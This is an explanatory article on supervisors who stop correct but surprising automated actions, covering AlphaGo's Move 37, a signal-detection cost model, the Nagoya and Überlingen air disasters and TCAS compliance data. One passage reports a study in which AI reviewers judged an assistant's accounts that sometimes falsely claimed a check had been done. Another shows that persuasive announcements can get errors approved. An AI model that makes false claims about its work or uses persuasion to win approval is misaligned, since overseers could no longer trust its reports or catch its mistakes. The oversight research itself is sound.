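# Making correct but surprising AI actions understandable to supervisors before they intervene

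## Correct actions that look wrong to the person in charge

People who supervise automated systems can usually stop them, and sometimes they stop a system that was about to do the right thing. For example, a safety driver might brake a self-driving car that had already detected the cyclist, or a programmer might reject an AI agent's command that looks odd but is sound. The person's alarm is often reasonable, because the action did look wrong. Researchers in aviation, robotics, driving and artificial intelligence have all encountered this problem. Much of their work is on whether a signal or an explanation before an unusual action would keep people from blocking correct actions without also persuading them to allow wrong ones.

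The best-known action of this kind is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the London company DeepMind. In March 2016 it played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that a DeepMind employee named Huang placed the program's stones by hand. At move 37 of the second game, he put a black stone in open space on the fifth line. Go players prize the corners and edges, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a live viewer's account, says it looked like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side. Michael Redmond, the professional commenting on the English broadcast, thought at first that the move had been transmitted wrongly. "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move," he told viewers, according to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine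 creativity*, and his co-host Chris Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took almost 16 minutes to reply, and he lost the game. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

The quality of Move 37 is less certain than its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Later Go programs rate it less highly. KataGo, one of the strongest, would have played the same move after one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But KataGo's main developer points out, in the discussion under *What was so great about Move 37*, that KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes around the move, and that AlphaGo had other options about as good. So the move was sound,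 and probably one of several sound moves. If someone had blocked it and AlphaGo had played its next choice, the program might have lost very little. The harm from a mistaken stop depends a great deal on what happens instead.

The same developer doubts that anyone could explain the move in words, since it rests on a feel for which positions will turn out well 50 or 100 moves later. If so, explanations may not solve the problem in cases like this. But Redmond first suspected a clerical error, and confirmation that the program had chosen that point would have ruled this out without any explanation of the strategy.

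### Four outcomes

One participant in the Move 37 discussion describes the commentator Michael Redmond placing AlphaGo's stone on his display board, then moving it to another point because he assumed it was a misclick. This was harmless because his board had no effect on the game, and nobody in Seoul could veto AlphaGo's moves. If Redmond had had a veto, he would have been a *supervisor*, meaning the person or model that watches an automated system and can stop, replace or approve its actions. Changing the move in the game would then have been an *override*, meaning any act by which the supervisor stops, replaces or counteracts what the system is doing.

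An action can be right or wrong, and the supervisor can allow it or stop it, which makes four possible outcomes. An action counts as right here if it would turn out well when left alone, even if a better one was available. The supervisor decides correctly by allowing a right action or stopping a wrong one. A *false alarm* occurs when the supervisor stops a right action, and a *wrong approval* occurs when the supervisor allows a harmful or mistaken one. The supervisor usually has to decide before anyone can know how the action would turn out.

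Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its output and halt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). It also requires that they stay aware of the tendency towards *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. The law firm VdA gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

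### Surprise as a warning sign

Supervisors rarely see directly that an action is wrong and have to judge from evidence, some of it weak. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a general framework. The overseer notices cues, such as an output far outside the usual range or a breach of a professional rule, and intervenes once enough evidence has accumulated to warrant it.

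Signal detection theory separates two quantities that a simple accuracy score combines. *Sensitivity* is how well the supervisor can tell wrong actions from right ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of trouble the supervisor wants before stopping an action. A supervisor who catches more errors this month than last may have improved her judgement, or she may just have become more nervous and be stopping more actions of every kind, including correct ones.

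A *surprising action* is one that differs from what the supervisor expected, whether or not it is correct. Surprise is a sensible cue because a malfunctioning system will often do something odd. But a system that has better information than its supervisor, or has searched further ahead, will also do odd things when it is working well, so surprise alone is a poor signal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that monitoring "needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one".

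A supervisor who stops every surprising action can stop more right actions than wrong ones, even if wrong actions are much more likely to look surprising. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, and the supervisor is surprised by 16 of the wrong actions (80%) and 49 of the 980 right ones (5%). Stopping every surprising action would catch 16 wrong actions but also stop 49 right ones, so about three in four stops would be false alarms. The other 4 wrong actions would go through because nothing about them looked odd. This can happen even when the supervisor is careful, because right actions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, and a small fraction of them can be more than all the errors.

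Is that a bad policy? It depends on what each mistake costs. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies signal detection to people working with automated aids, the best criterion depends on the value the person places on each of the four outcomes. For the example here, the standard rule is to stop surprising actions when

$$\frac{P(\text{surprising} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{surprising} \mid \text{right})} > \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{wrong approval}}}$$

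where each $C$ is how much worse that error is than the correct decision about the same action. The left side is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. The first fraction on the right is 49. Stopping every surprise therefore beats stopping nothing only if a wrong approval costs more than about three times as much as a false alarm (49/16 ≈ 3.1). For a system that can kill someone, that is an easy condition to meet, and a supervisor who stops 49 good actions may be behaving quite reasonably. For an assistant that files documents it may well fail.

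### Adding an announcement

Now suppose the system makes an *announcement*, a signal or message before an action about what the system will do and sometimes why, and this leads the supervisor to let through 80% of the surprising correct actions and 10% of the surprising wrong ones. On average, about 39 of the 49 correct actions then go ahead, but the supervisor also approves 1.6 more wrong ones.

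Now suppose the announcement is much more persuasive, so that the supervisor lets through half of the surprising wrong actions and still 80% of the surprising right ones. The table compares the policies using the same invented numbers. Its last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each wrong approval as 10.

| Policy | Right actions stopped | Wrong actions let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
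| Stop nothing | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Stop every surprise | 49 | 4 | 89 |
| Stop surprises unless the announcement clears them up | 9.8 | 5.6 | 65.8 |
| The same, with the more persuasive announcement | 9.8 | 12 | 129.8 |

With these weights on the two kinds of error, the first announcement is well worth having, and the persuasive one is worse than no announcement at all. Their false-alarm figures are identical, so a company that measured its explanations only by how many needless stops they prevented would rate them equally. If it also counted total interruptions, it would prefer the persuasive one, which produces about 18 stops rather than 24. The first announcement stays worthwhile until a wrong approval is 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the persuasive one until it is 4.9 times as bad.

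All this assumes that announcements make supervisors more willing to approve, which isn't guaranteed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as supervisors. Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations that either were correct or violated exactly one of the customer's criteria. The study held the recommendations and the supporting customer reviews fixed, and varied the account of how an assistant had reached its choice. Some recommendations came with no account, others with a short summary or a detailed walkthrough. The most elaborate version added a claim to have double-checked the criterion at issue, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

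Longer accounts made the reviewing models more likely to reject recommendations, though the two Claude models in the test barely changed. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Error detection remained high, with the models catching 99.3% of the errors when given no account and 100% when given the most elaborate one. Part of the cause of the wrongful rejections was that in half of the trials nothing on the screen showed which restaurant a given review was about, so the reviewing model could not check the confident claims it was given. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced the false alarms, though some of the extra suspicion remained.

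More explanation can lead to more false alarms, at least when it adds claims faster than it adds ways to check them. The near-perfect error detection calls for more caution, because the review that exposed each error was always in view. The result doesn't cover errors whose evidence the supervisor cannot see. Redmond was closer to that situation, in which a persuasive announcement could do the most harm.

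### Where the surprise comes from

Actions surprise supervisors for different reasons, and an announcement that helps with one may not help with another. *Mode confusion* occurs when a supervisor believes an automated system is in a different operating state from the one it is in, as when a pilot pushes on the controls without realising that the autopilot is set to climb. Behaviour is *legible* when an observer can quickly and correctly infer its goal. It is *predictable* when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A plan is *explicable* when it is close to the one an observer would expect based on their own understanding of the system and the task.

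Move 37 shows why it helps to distinguish these cases. Redmond knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, so a clearer display of its goal would not have helped him. He could not predict the move because it did not fit his understanding of good Go. A pilot with mode confusion, by contrast, may understand flying very well but be wrong about one setting.

### What an override can cost

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is losing the good that the system's action would have done. Stopping an action halfway can also be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Perez gives the example of an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press and which works at once, so pressing it without cause can injure riders. Gaube and colleagues therefore say that the most demanding kind of oversight should reduce the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI.

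Delay is a problem even when the supervisor eventually approves the action. Lee had no power to override the surprising move, but it still took up more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. Late in the game he was playing on one-minute allowances and seemed to stumble for lack of time. A supervisor who pauses to think about a strange action may likewise approve it too late for it to be useful.

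The opposite error is wrong approval, which also happens with escalators. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In his analysis, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. This is a strong reason to worry about people failing to intervene, but weak evidence about how often they intervene needlessly, because a collection of harms will mostly leave out good actions that somebody blocked.

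That gap in the record can also lead supervisors to a false conclusion, which is the least visible harm. A supervisor overrides a strange action, nothing bad happens, and she concludes that the override worked. If the action was correct, nothing bad would have happened without the override either, but nobody got to see that. She may then become more suspicious of strange actions, and if engineers use her override as training data, the system may learn to avoid an action that was right. Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback on past outcomes to help overseers read cues correctly, but an override prevents the outcome that would have provided this feedback. Redmond could find out that he had misjudged move 37 because the move stood and the game continued.

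## The Nagoya crash of 1994: pilots against an autopilot they had misread

Unlike Redmond when he doubted move 37, a pilot who doubts an autopilot can intervene at once, and if the autopilot stays on, the two may move the controls in opposite directions. This happened on the evening of 26 April 1994, when China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed next to the runway at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The official report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), found no malfunction that contributed to the crash, and the autopilot had worked as Airbus designed it to.

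### A hundred seconds

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, with the autopilots off and the runway in sight. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the thrust lever knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when they grip the knob. The lever starts a *go-around*, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away to try again. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. Within seconds the captain noticed, told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, and said "disengage it".

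Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The Commission could not determine which one, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. The aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots came on in that mode and began to raise the nose. The first officer was already pushing the control column forward to lower it, and the captain told him to keep pushing.

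The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilot could also tilt the whole stabiliser. Stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabiliser by one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators by one degree. While the first officer held the elevators down, the autopilot took about 17 seconds to tilt the stabiliser the other way, from 5.3° nose-up to its limit of 12.3°.

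At first the pushing seemed to work. The elevator and stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out, the first officer reduced thrust, and the aircraft sank back towards the proper path. The captain remarked twice more that they were in go-around mode. After 44 seconds the first officer switched the autopilots off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was, and he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

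The aircraft was now slow, and its wings were meeting the air at a steep angle, so the A300's automatic stall protection applied full thrust. On this aircraft more thrust also raises the nose, and with the stabiliser fully nose-up the elevators could not hold it down. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and reduced the thrust. Eight seconds later he gave up on landing and called for a go-around. As thrust increased again, the nose rose to almost 53°, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

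### In what sense the autopilot was right

Climbing was the correct response to the mode the autopilot was in and would almost certainly have been safe, so the first officer's push against it was a false alarm. But neither pilot had meant to select that mode, and both wanted to land. They may not have known that an autopilot was carrying out the climb they were resisting, whereas a pilot who refuses correct collision-avoidance advice knows what the system has advised.

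The pilots could have safely let the aircraft climb and flown another approach, using some extra fuel and arriving late. They could also have safely switched the autopilots off straight away, while the stabiliser was still near its normal setting, and landed by hand. Pushing against an autopilot that was still on was more dangerous than either. The push caused a deviation from the planned climb, which the autopilot trimmed to correct, so the longer the first officer pushed, the further the stabiliser moved. This had little visible effect on the aircraft's path until the thrust increased. When the captain finally decided to go around, which the autopilot had begun doing a minute earlier, the aircraft could no longer fly the manoeuvre without a large correction to the trim.

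A partial override like this falls between allowing an action and stopping it. The pilots had countered the autopilot's effect on the flight path, but it was still acting on the stabiliser. The override's early success was also misleading, because an aircraft returning to its descent path looks under control.

### What hid the conflict

This kind of accident is usually called mode confusion. In the working definition in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a mistaken belief about the mode leads pilots to "make inappropriate requests or responses". Nagoya fits this only in part, because the display showed GO AROUND and the captain read the mode out more than once. The crew did not understand how to leave the mode or what the autopilot would do while they pushed the control column.

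Pressing the button for land mode, which the crew probably did, had no effect while go-around mode was active. A pilot first had to leave go-around mode by selecting another mode for steering and another for climb or descent. The Commission also found that changing only the climb or descent mode would remove the words GO AROUND from the display while part of the go-around function stayed active.

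The Commission offered three possible explanations for the captain's orders to push on the control column. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around. He may also have believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, as his experience on the Boeing 747 might have suggested. The rules for flying the A300 encouraged this belief, because they allowed pilots to help the autopilot by pressing on the column while it was lining the aircraft up with the runway's radio beams.

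Several features of the cockpit kept the truth from them:

- The trim made no sound. When a pilot moved the stabiliser continuously by hand, the crew heard a tone called the "whooler", but the autopilot moved it silently. A wheel and an indicator between the seats did show the movement, though it was night and the cockpit was dark.
- The A300 had no warning light for a stabiliser that was badly out of position, as the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), pointed out in a letter to the American aviation regulator.
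- In most other conditions a push of about 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode at that height it did not.
- The trim switches on the control column did nothing while the autopilots were on. The first officer seems to have pressed his three times.

The whooler originally sounded under the autopilot as well. The British regulator then asked Airbus to reduce the sound in the last moments of automatic landings, when it went off excessively, and Airbus removed it in every phase of flight whenever an autopilot was in command. The Commission thought that a continuous tone would have made the crew suspect that something was wrong and check.

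The control column's resistance was the strongest remaining clue, and only the first officer could feel it. He did not tell the captain how heavy the column felt. The captain kept giving instructions without checking whether the mode had changed.

Airbus had warned pilots about the danger in the operating manual, but confusingly. It described the ability to overpower the autopilot as a protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, and told pilots not to use it when the autopilot was working normally. The Commission objected that pilots had no criterion for telling the two situations apart. Pilots needed to know whether the autopilot was behaving abnormally before they could know whether it was safe to overpower it.

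### Earlier incidents and a modification left for later

The Nagoya crash was at least the fourth event of its kind on these Airbus types. In the first, in March 1985, an A300-600 went badly out of trim after a different change of autopilot mode. France's accident investigators, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, summarised two that were more like Nagoya. In one, near Helsinki in January 1989, a pilot accidentally engaged go-around mode and pushed against the autopilot for ten seconds. The nose later rose to 35.5° and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered.

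In the other, near Moscow in February 1991, the crew of an A310 wanted the go-around. The pilot thought the autopilot was raising the nose too far and pushed to limit it, and the autopilot responded by trimming the stabiliser to 12° nose-up. Once the aircraft had climbed high enough for a push to disconnect the autopilot, it disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand with the stabiliser far out of position. The aircraft stalled three times before the pilot regained control by reducing power. The system was carrying out the manoeuvre its supervisors wanted, but an override meant only to soften that manoeuvre still nearly destroyed the aircraft.

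In June 1993, ten months before the crash, Airbus issued a service bulletin for a change to the flight control computers. With the change, a push of more than 15 kilograms would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", so China Airlines decided to make it when a computer next needed repair. None went in for repair before the crash. The Commission concluded that the change would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. The Commission criticised Airbus for acting slowly and for not explaining the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to see the urgency. It also thought the French authorities should have pressed for the change sooner.

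Training had not corrected the pilots' misunderstanding of the autopilot. After the Moscow incident, the simulator course that the first officer attended in France added an exercise on misuse of the autopilot in a go-around. His instructor's sheet showed that he had completed it, but the investigators could not find out what he had done in it. The captain trained at another airline's simulator, where the course checklist did not include the exercise.

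After the crash, investigators mainly recommended two changes. They wanted any firm push on the column to disconnect the autopilot, so that a pilot could no longer push against it while it stayed engaged, and they wanted the crew to be told when they and the autopilot were in conflict. The NTSB asked for both changes, at every altitude and in every mode, along with better training. It noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots already disconnected in several ways when a pilot opposed them. It concluded that either an automatic disconnection or an alert for the moving stabiliser would probably have prevented the accident. In January 1995, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents recommended that pilots always have priority over the automatic systems, through disconnection, a clear message about the contradiction, or both.

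The Moscow incident shows why disconnecting the autopilot may not be enough. If the autopilot disconnects after the trim has moved, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission therefore also asked Airbus to consider preventing the abnormal trim, and to study warnings that would work whether the autopilot was on or off. It doubted that more training could solve the problem, because people think less well under stress and a crew has very little time in such an emergency.

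### What accident reports leave out

Nobody writes an accident report about a pilot who pushes against the autopilot for three seconds, realises what is happening and switches it off. Investigators therefore see the misunderstandings that end badly but can't count the harmless ones, or the times when a pilot stopped an autopilot that really was about to cause harm. The Nagoya crash shows that a partial override can destroy an aircraft, but not how often pilots override a correctly working autopilot or what share of those overrides cause any harm.

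*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, incidents and conversations with pilots as well as accidents. Woods and Sarter use the term *automation surprise* for cases where the automated flight system surprises the crew by acting or failing to act. In their account, most such breakdowns have no significant consequences, partly because experienced crews work around them. The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just been instructed to, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three were present at Nagoya. Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, when there may be little room left to recover.

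The same two researchers had tested pilots' understanding directly in an experiment published eight months before the crash. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the type, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The flight included routine tasks and rarer events chosen to expose misunderstandings of the flight management system, the computers that guide the aircraft along its route. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots how they would handle events there was no time to simulate.

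Most pilots managed the routine tasks but did much worse on the rarer ones. When asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. Only 5 knew the height at which go-around mode becomes available during a landing. When asked how to leave approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams, 7 knew no way to do it, and 6 wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. The Nagoya crew probably made a similar mistake with the land button.

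One of the simulated failures removed the vertical guidance signal during the final descent, and its indicators disappeared from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, so a signal that consists of something disappearing is evidently easy to miss.

These pilots were 20 volunteers on a different aircraft, and some of the failures were wrong answers to questions, which a pilot might have corrected in the moment. Two pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted it, since a pilot who didn't expect the throttles to advance would have no reason to hold them. Sarter and Woods also found signs that pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, surveys that ask pilots whether they understand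 the automation will understate the problem.

In a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of a working flight system doing something unexpected and asked them to explain why. Of the 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. Each pilot saw three of five scenarios. An explanation was acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even if it left out how that cause produced the behaviour. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

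| What surprised the pilot | What lay behind it | Pilots explaining it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flew through the radio beam marking the runway's centreline | The turn onto it was too sharp | 83% |
| Aircraft kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The system had already begun capturing the old altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| Aircraft did not turn just after takeoff | The system holds the takeoff track up to a certain height | 48% |
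| Aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| Aircraft missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | The outcome depended on calculations hidden from the pilot | 21% |

The study's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but in the detailed results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.

Pilots did best on the scenario that would also have troubled someone flying by hand, and worst where the cause lay in stored data and calculations they could not see. Captains in the sample averaged almost 11,000 flight hours and first officers about 2,400, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot explained the scenarios. Mauro and colleagues had told participants that some scenarios might not apply to the aircraft they currently flew, which may have lowered the scores somewhat. On the other hand, the pilots were answering a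 questionnaire in a discussion session, without the pressure of flying an aircraft at 1,000 feet.

### Showing what comes next

If experience doesn't close these gaps, cockpit design could make up for some of them. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes an "interpreter" display, a simple graphical screen that answers two questions about the automated flight system: "What's it doing now? What will it do next?" Pilots would see the behaviour itself instead of having to recall it from a mode label. The Nagoya crew needed something close to this, since they could read the label but did not foresee the result.

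The evidence for the display is still early. Mumaw describes initial evaluation work and bases the design on a handful of earlier designs that had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. It is hard to say whether the display would have saved Flight 140. It would have had to show the stabiliser moving against the pilot's push, and somebody would have had to look at it. The captain was probably watching the runway, but he would still have heard a sound, which is a reason to combine the display with an audible alert for the most dangerous conflicts.

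Researchers had understood the faults of these interfaces for more than three decades when Mumaw wrote, yet those in the newest airliners had changed little. He attributes this to economics. Manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between versions of an aircraft under a common licence rating, which a redesigned cockpit puts at risk. A redesign also makes certification less certain and adds training costs. He therefore calls the display a plan B, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing cockpits without replacing anything.

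### Looking for confusing modes before flight

Engineers can also check the mode logic for problems before anyone flies with it. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins and NASA's Langley Research Center did this for a hypothetical but realistic flight guidance system. They first wrote an executable model of its modes and connected it to a simulated flight deck, so that designers, pilots and human-factors specialists could watch it run and comment. They then translated the model into a mathematical form that software could analyse.

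The second step treats the guidance system as a machine with a finite number of states, in which each input determines the next state and what the crew sees. An engineer writes down a rule that should always hold, and the software looks for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. The French recommendation after Nagoya, for example, could become the rule

$$\text{autopilot on} \;\land\; \text{pilot opposes trim} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{disconnection} \;\lor\; \text{alert}$$

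Given an accurate model of the A300's logic, the software should report that the rule fails and list the steps that lead to the failure: selecting go-around, switching on the autopilot at 1,000 feet, and pushing the column. A human reviewer could miss this combination because the rule holds in most other modes.

Earlier work at Langley had used a theorem prover, a program that helps a person construct proofs about a system. In *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, Luettgen and Carreno (1999) instead tried model checkers, which explore a system's possible states automatically. They compared three model checkers, Murphi, SMV and Spin, on a flight guidance system and found that the tools had complementary strengths.

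The method works only if somebody thinks of the right rule. It can show that the automation may change mode without alerting the crew, but simulator tests are needed to find out whether a real crew would then be confused. It is also most useful early. By 1993 Airbus knew about the conflict between column and trim from three incidents and had already written the software change, so another analysis would have added little. Flight 140 flew without the change because China Airlines had put off installing it until a computer needed repair.

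## Aircraft collision avoidance: advice pilots may refuse and a system that takes the controls

Unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners announces its instructions in a synthetic voice. On most aircraft TCAS cannot move the controls, so the pilots have to carry out the instructions themselves, and they can refuse.

TCAS works without help from the ground. The unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their positions and altitudes, and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. Above about 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when a possible conflict is less than 48 seconds away. If the predicted vertical gap is still too small at 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate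 so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilot flying should then disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, usually aiming for 1,500 feet per minute.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

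A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second screen, which was ten feet from the first according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert and tried to phone him eleven times, but the lines were down.

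The Tupolev's crew were already discussing the Boeing, which they could see on their TCAS display, when the "traffic, traffic" alert sounded in both cockpits 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, adding "I have crossing traffic". His message took almost eight seconds, and before he had finished, the instructor in command of the Tupolev told the pilot flying to descend.

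With 36 seconds left, just as that pilot pushed the control column forward, TCAS announced "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight said, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying pulled back on the column. The descent stopped getting steeper, but the plane kept descending.

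The controller had received no reply, so with 29 seconds left he repeated his order. The instructor acknowledged it at once, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock at 36,000 feet. It was actually at ten o'clock and had already descended about 400 feet, but his radar did not yet show the descent. He saw that the Tupolev was descending, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus.

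TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster 22 seconds before the collision. Nine seconds later they radioed that they were in a "TCAS descent", but the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency and the controller did not hear them. With eight seconds left, the Tupolev's crew heard "increase climb", and the copilot again pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

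### Two plans that would each have worked

The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. In a statement published with the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, Switzerland cited a simulation in which both crews obeyed the first two advisories and the aircraft stayed safely apart. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

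The Tupolev crew's refusal to climb was therefore a false alarm in this report's sense, although they could not hear the other aircraft's advisory to descend, which made climbing safe. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" has to know from training that TCAS is sending the other aircraft down, and one of the BFU's possible explanations is that the instructor did not know this well enough. He may also have had reservations about TCAS or been reluctant to question a controller. The controller had spoken first, sounded urgent and given a reason. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had said nothing.

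Russia objected that the crew could not follow the climb advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had placed the other aircraft above them. This is a fair defence of what they did near the end, but it does not explain the first refusal. The TCAS data show that the Tupolev was still near 36,000 feet when the first advisory came and took nearly 20 more seconds to reach 35,500.

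The written rules did not settle which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but elsewhere left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The crew had passed a TCAS course without any simulator practice, and their airline said they had never had a TCAS event in flight.

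TCAS could also have reversed its instructions, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev continued down. But the version on board would reverse an advisory only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so this condition was never met. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of direction would make pilots trust the system less. The later version 7.1, which European rules now require, adds logic for cases like this.

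### How often pilots follow the advice

Überlingen was a rare combination of failures, so it is weak evidence of how pilots ordinarily comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured ordinary compliance for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit a message to the radar when TCAS issues an advisory, which let the researchers compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next.

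Of 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, 144 could not be assessed because the message did not include the speed limit the pilot had to respect. After eight seconds, pilots were following 391 of the remaining 1,032 correctly (38%), and in 348 cases (34%) the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the instruction.

This sounds alarming, but it depends heavily on the method. The first method follows industry guidance and looks only at the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment, whatever it was doing when the advisory began. Most of the advisories were orders to level off, and the aircraft that received them were often climbing or descending fast. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. The standard response allows five seconds to react, followed by a change in vertical speed of about 483 feet per minute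 every second. After eight seconds, a pilot who does exactly this will still be climbing at

$$2{,}100 - 3 \times 483 \approx 650 \text{ feet per minute}$$

The first method can count this as flying the opposite way. Of the 348 opposite responses, 315 were to level-off orders.

The second method allows for the starting speed, the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. The table leaves out responses that were too strong.

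| Method and time after the advisory | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% |
| First method, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% |
| First method, 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | 11% |
| Second method, 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% |
| Second method, 12 seconds | 54% | 34% | 1% |

Under the first method, the results improve between 8 and 12 seconds partly because pilots have had enough time to respond. The groups also differ, because the 12-second figures leave out advisories that had already ended. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may overcount opposite responses and want recordings from the aircraft to determine whether it does.

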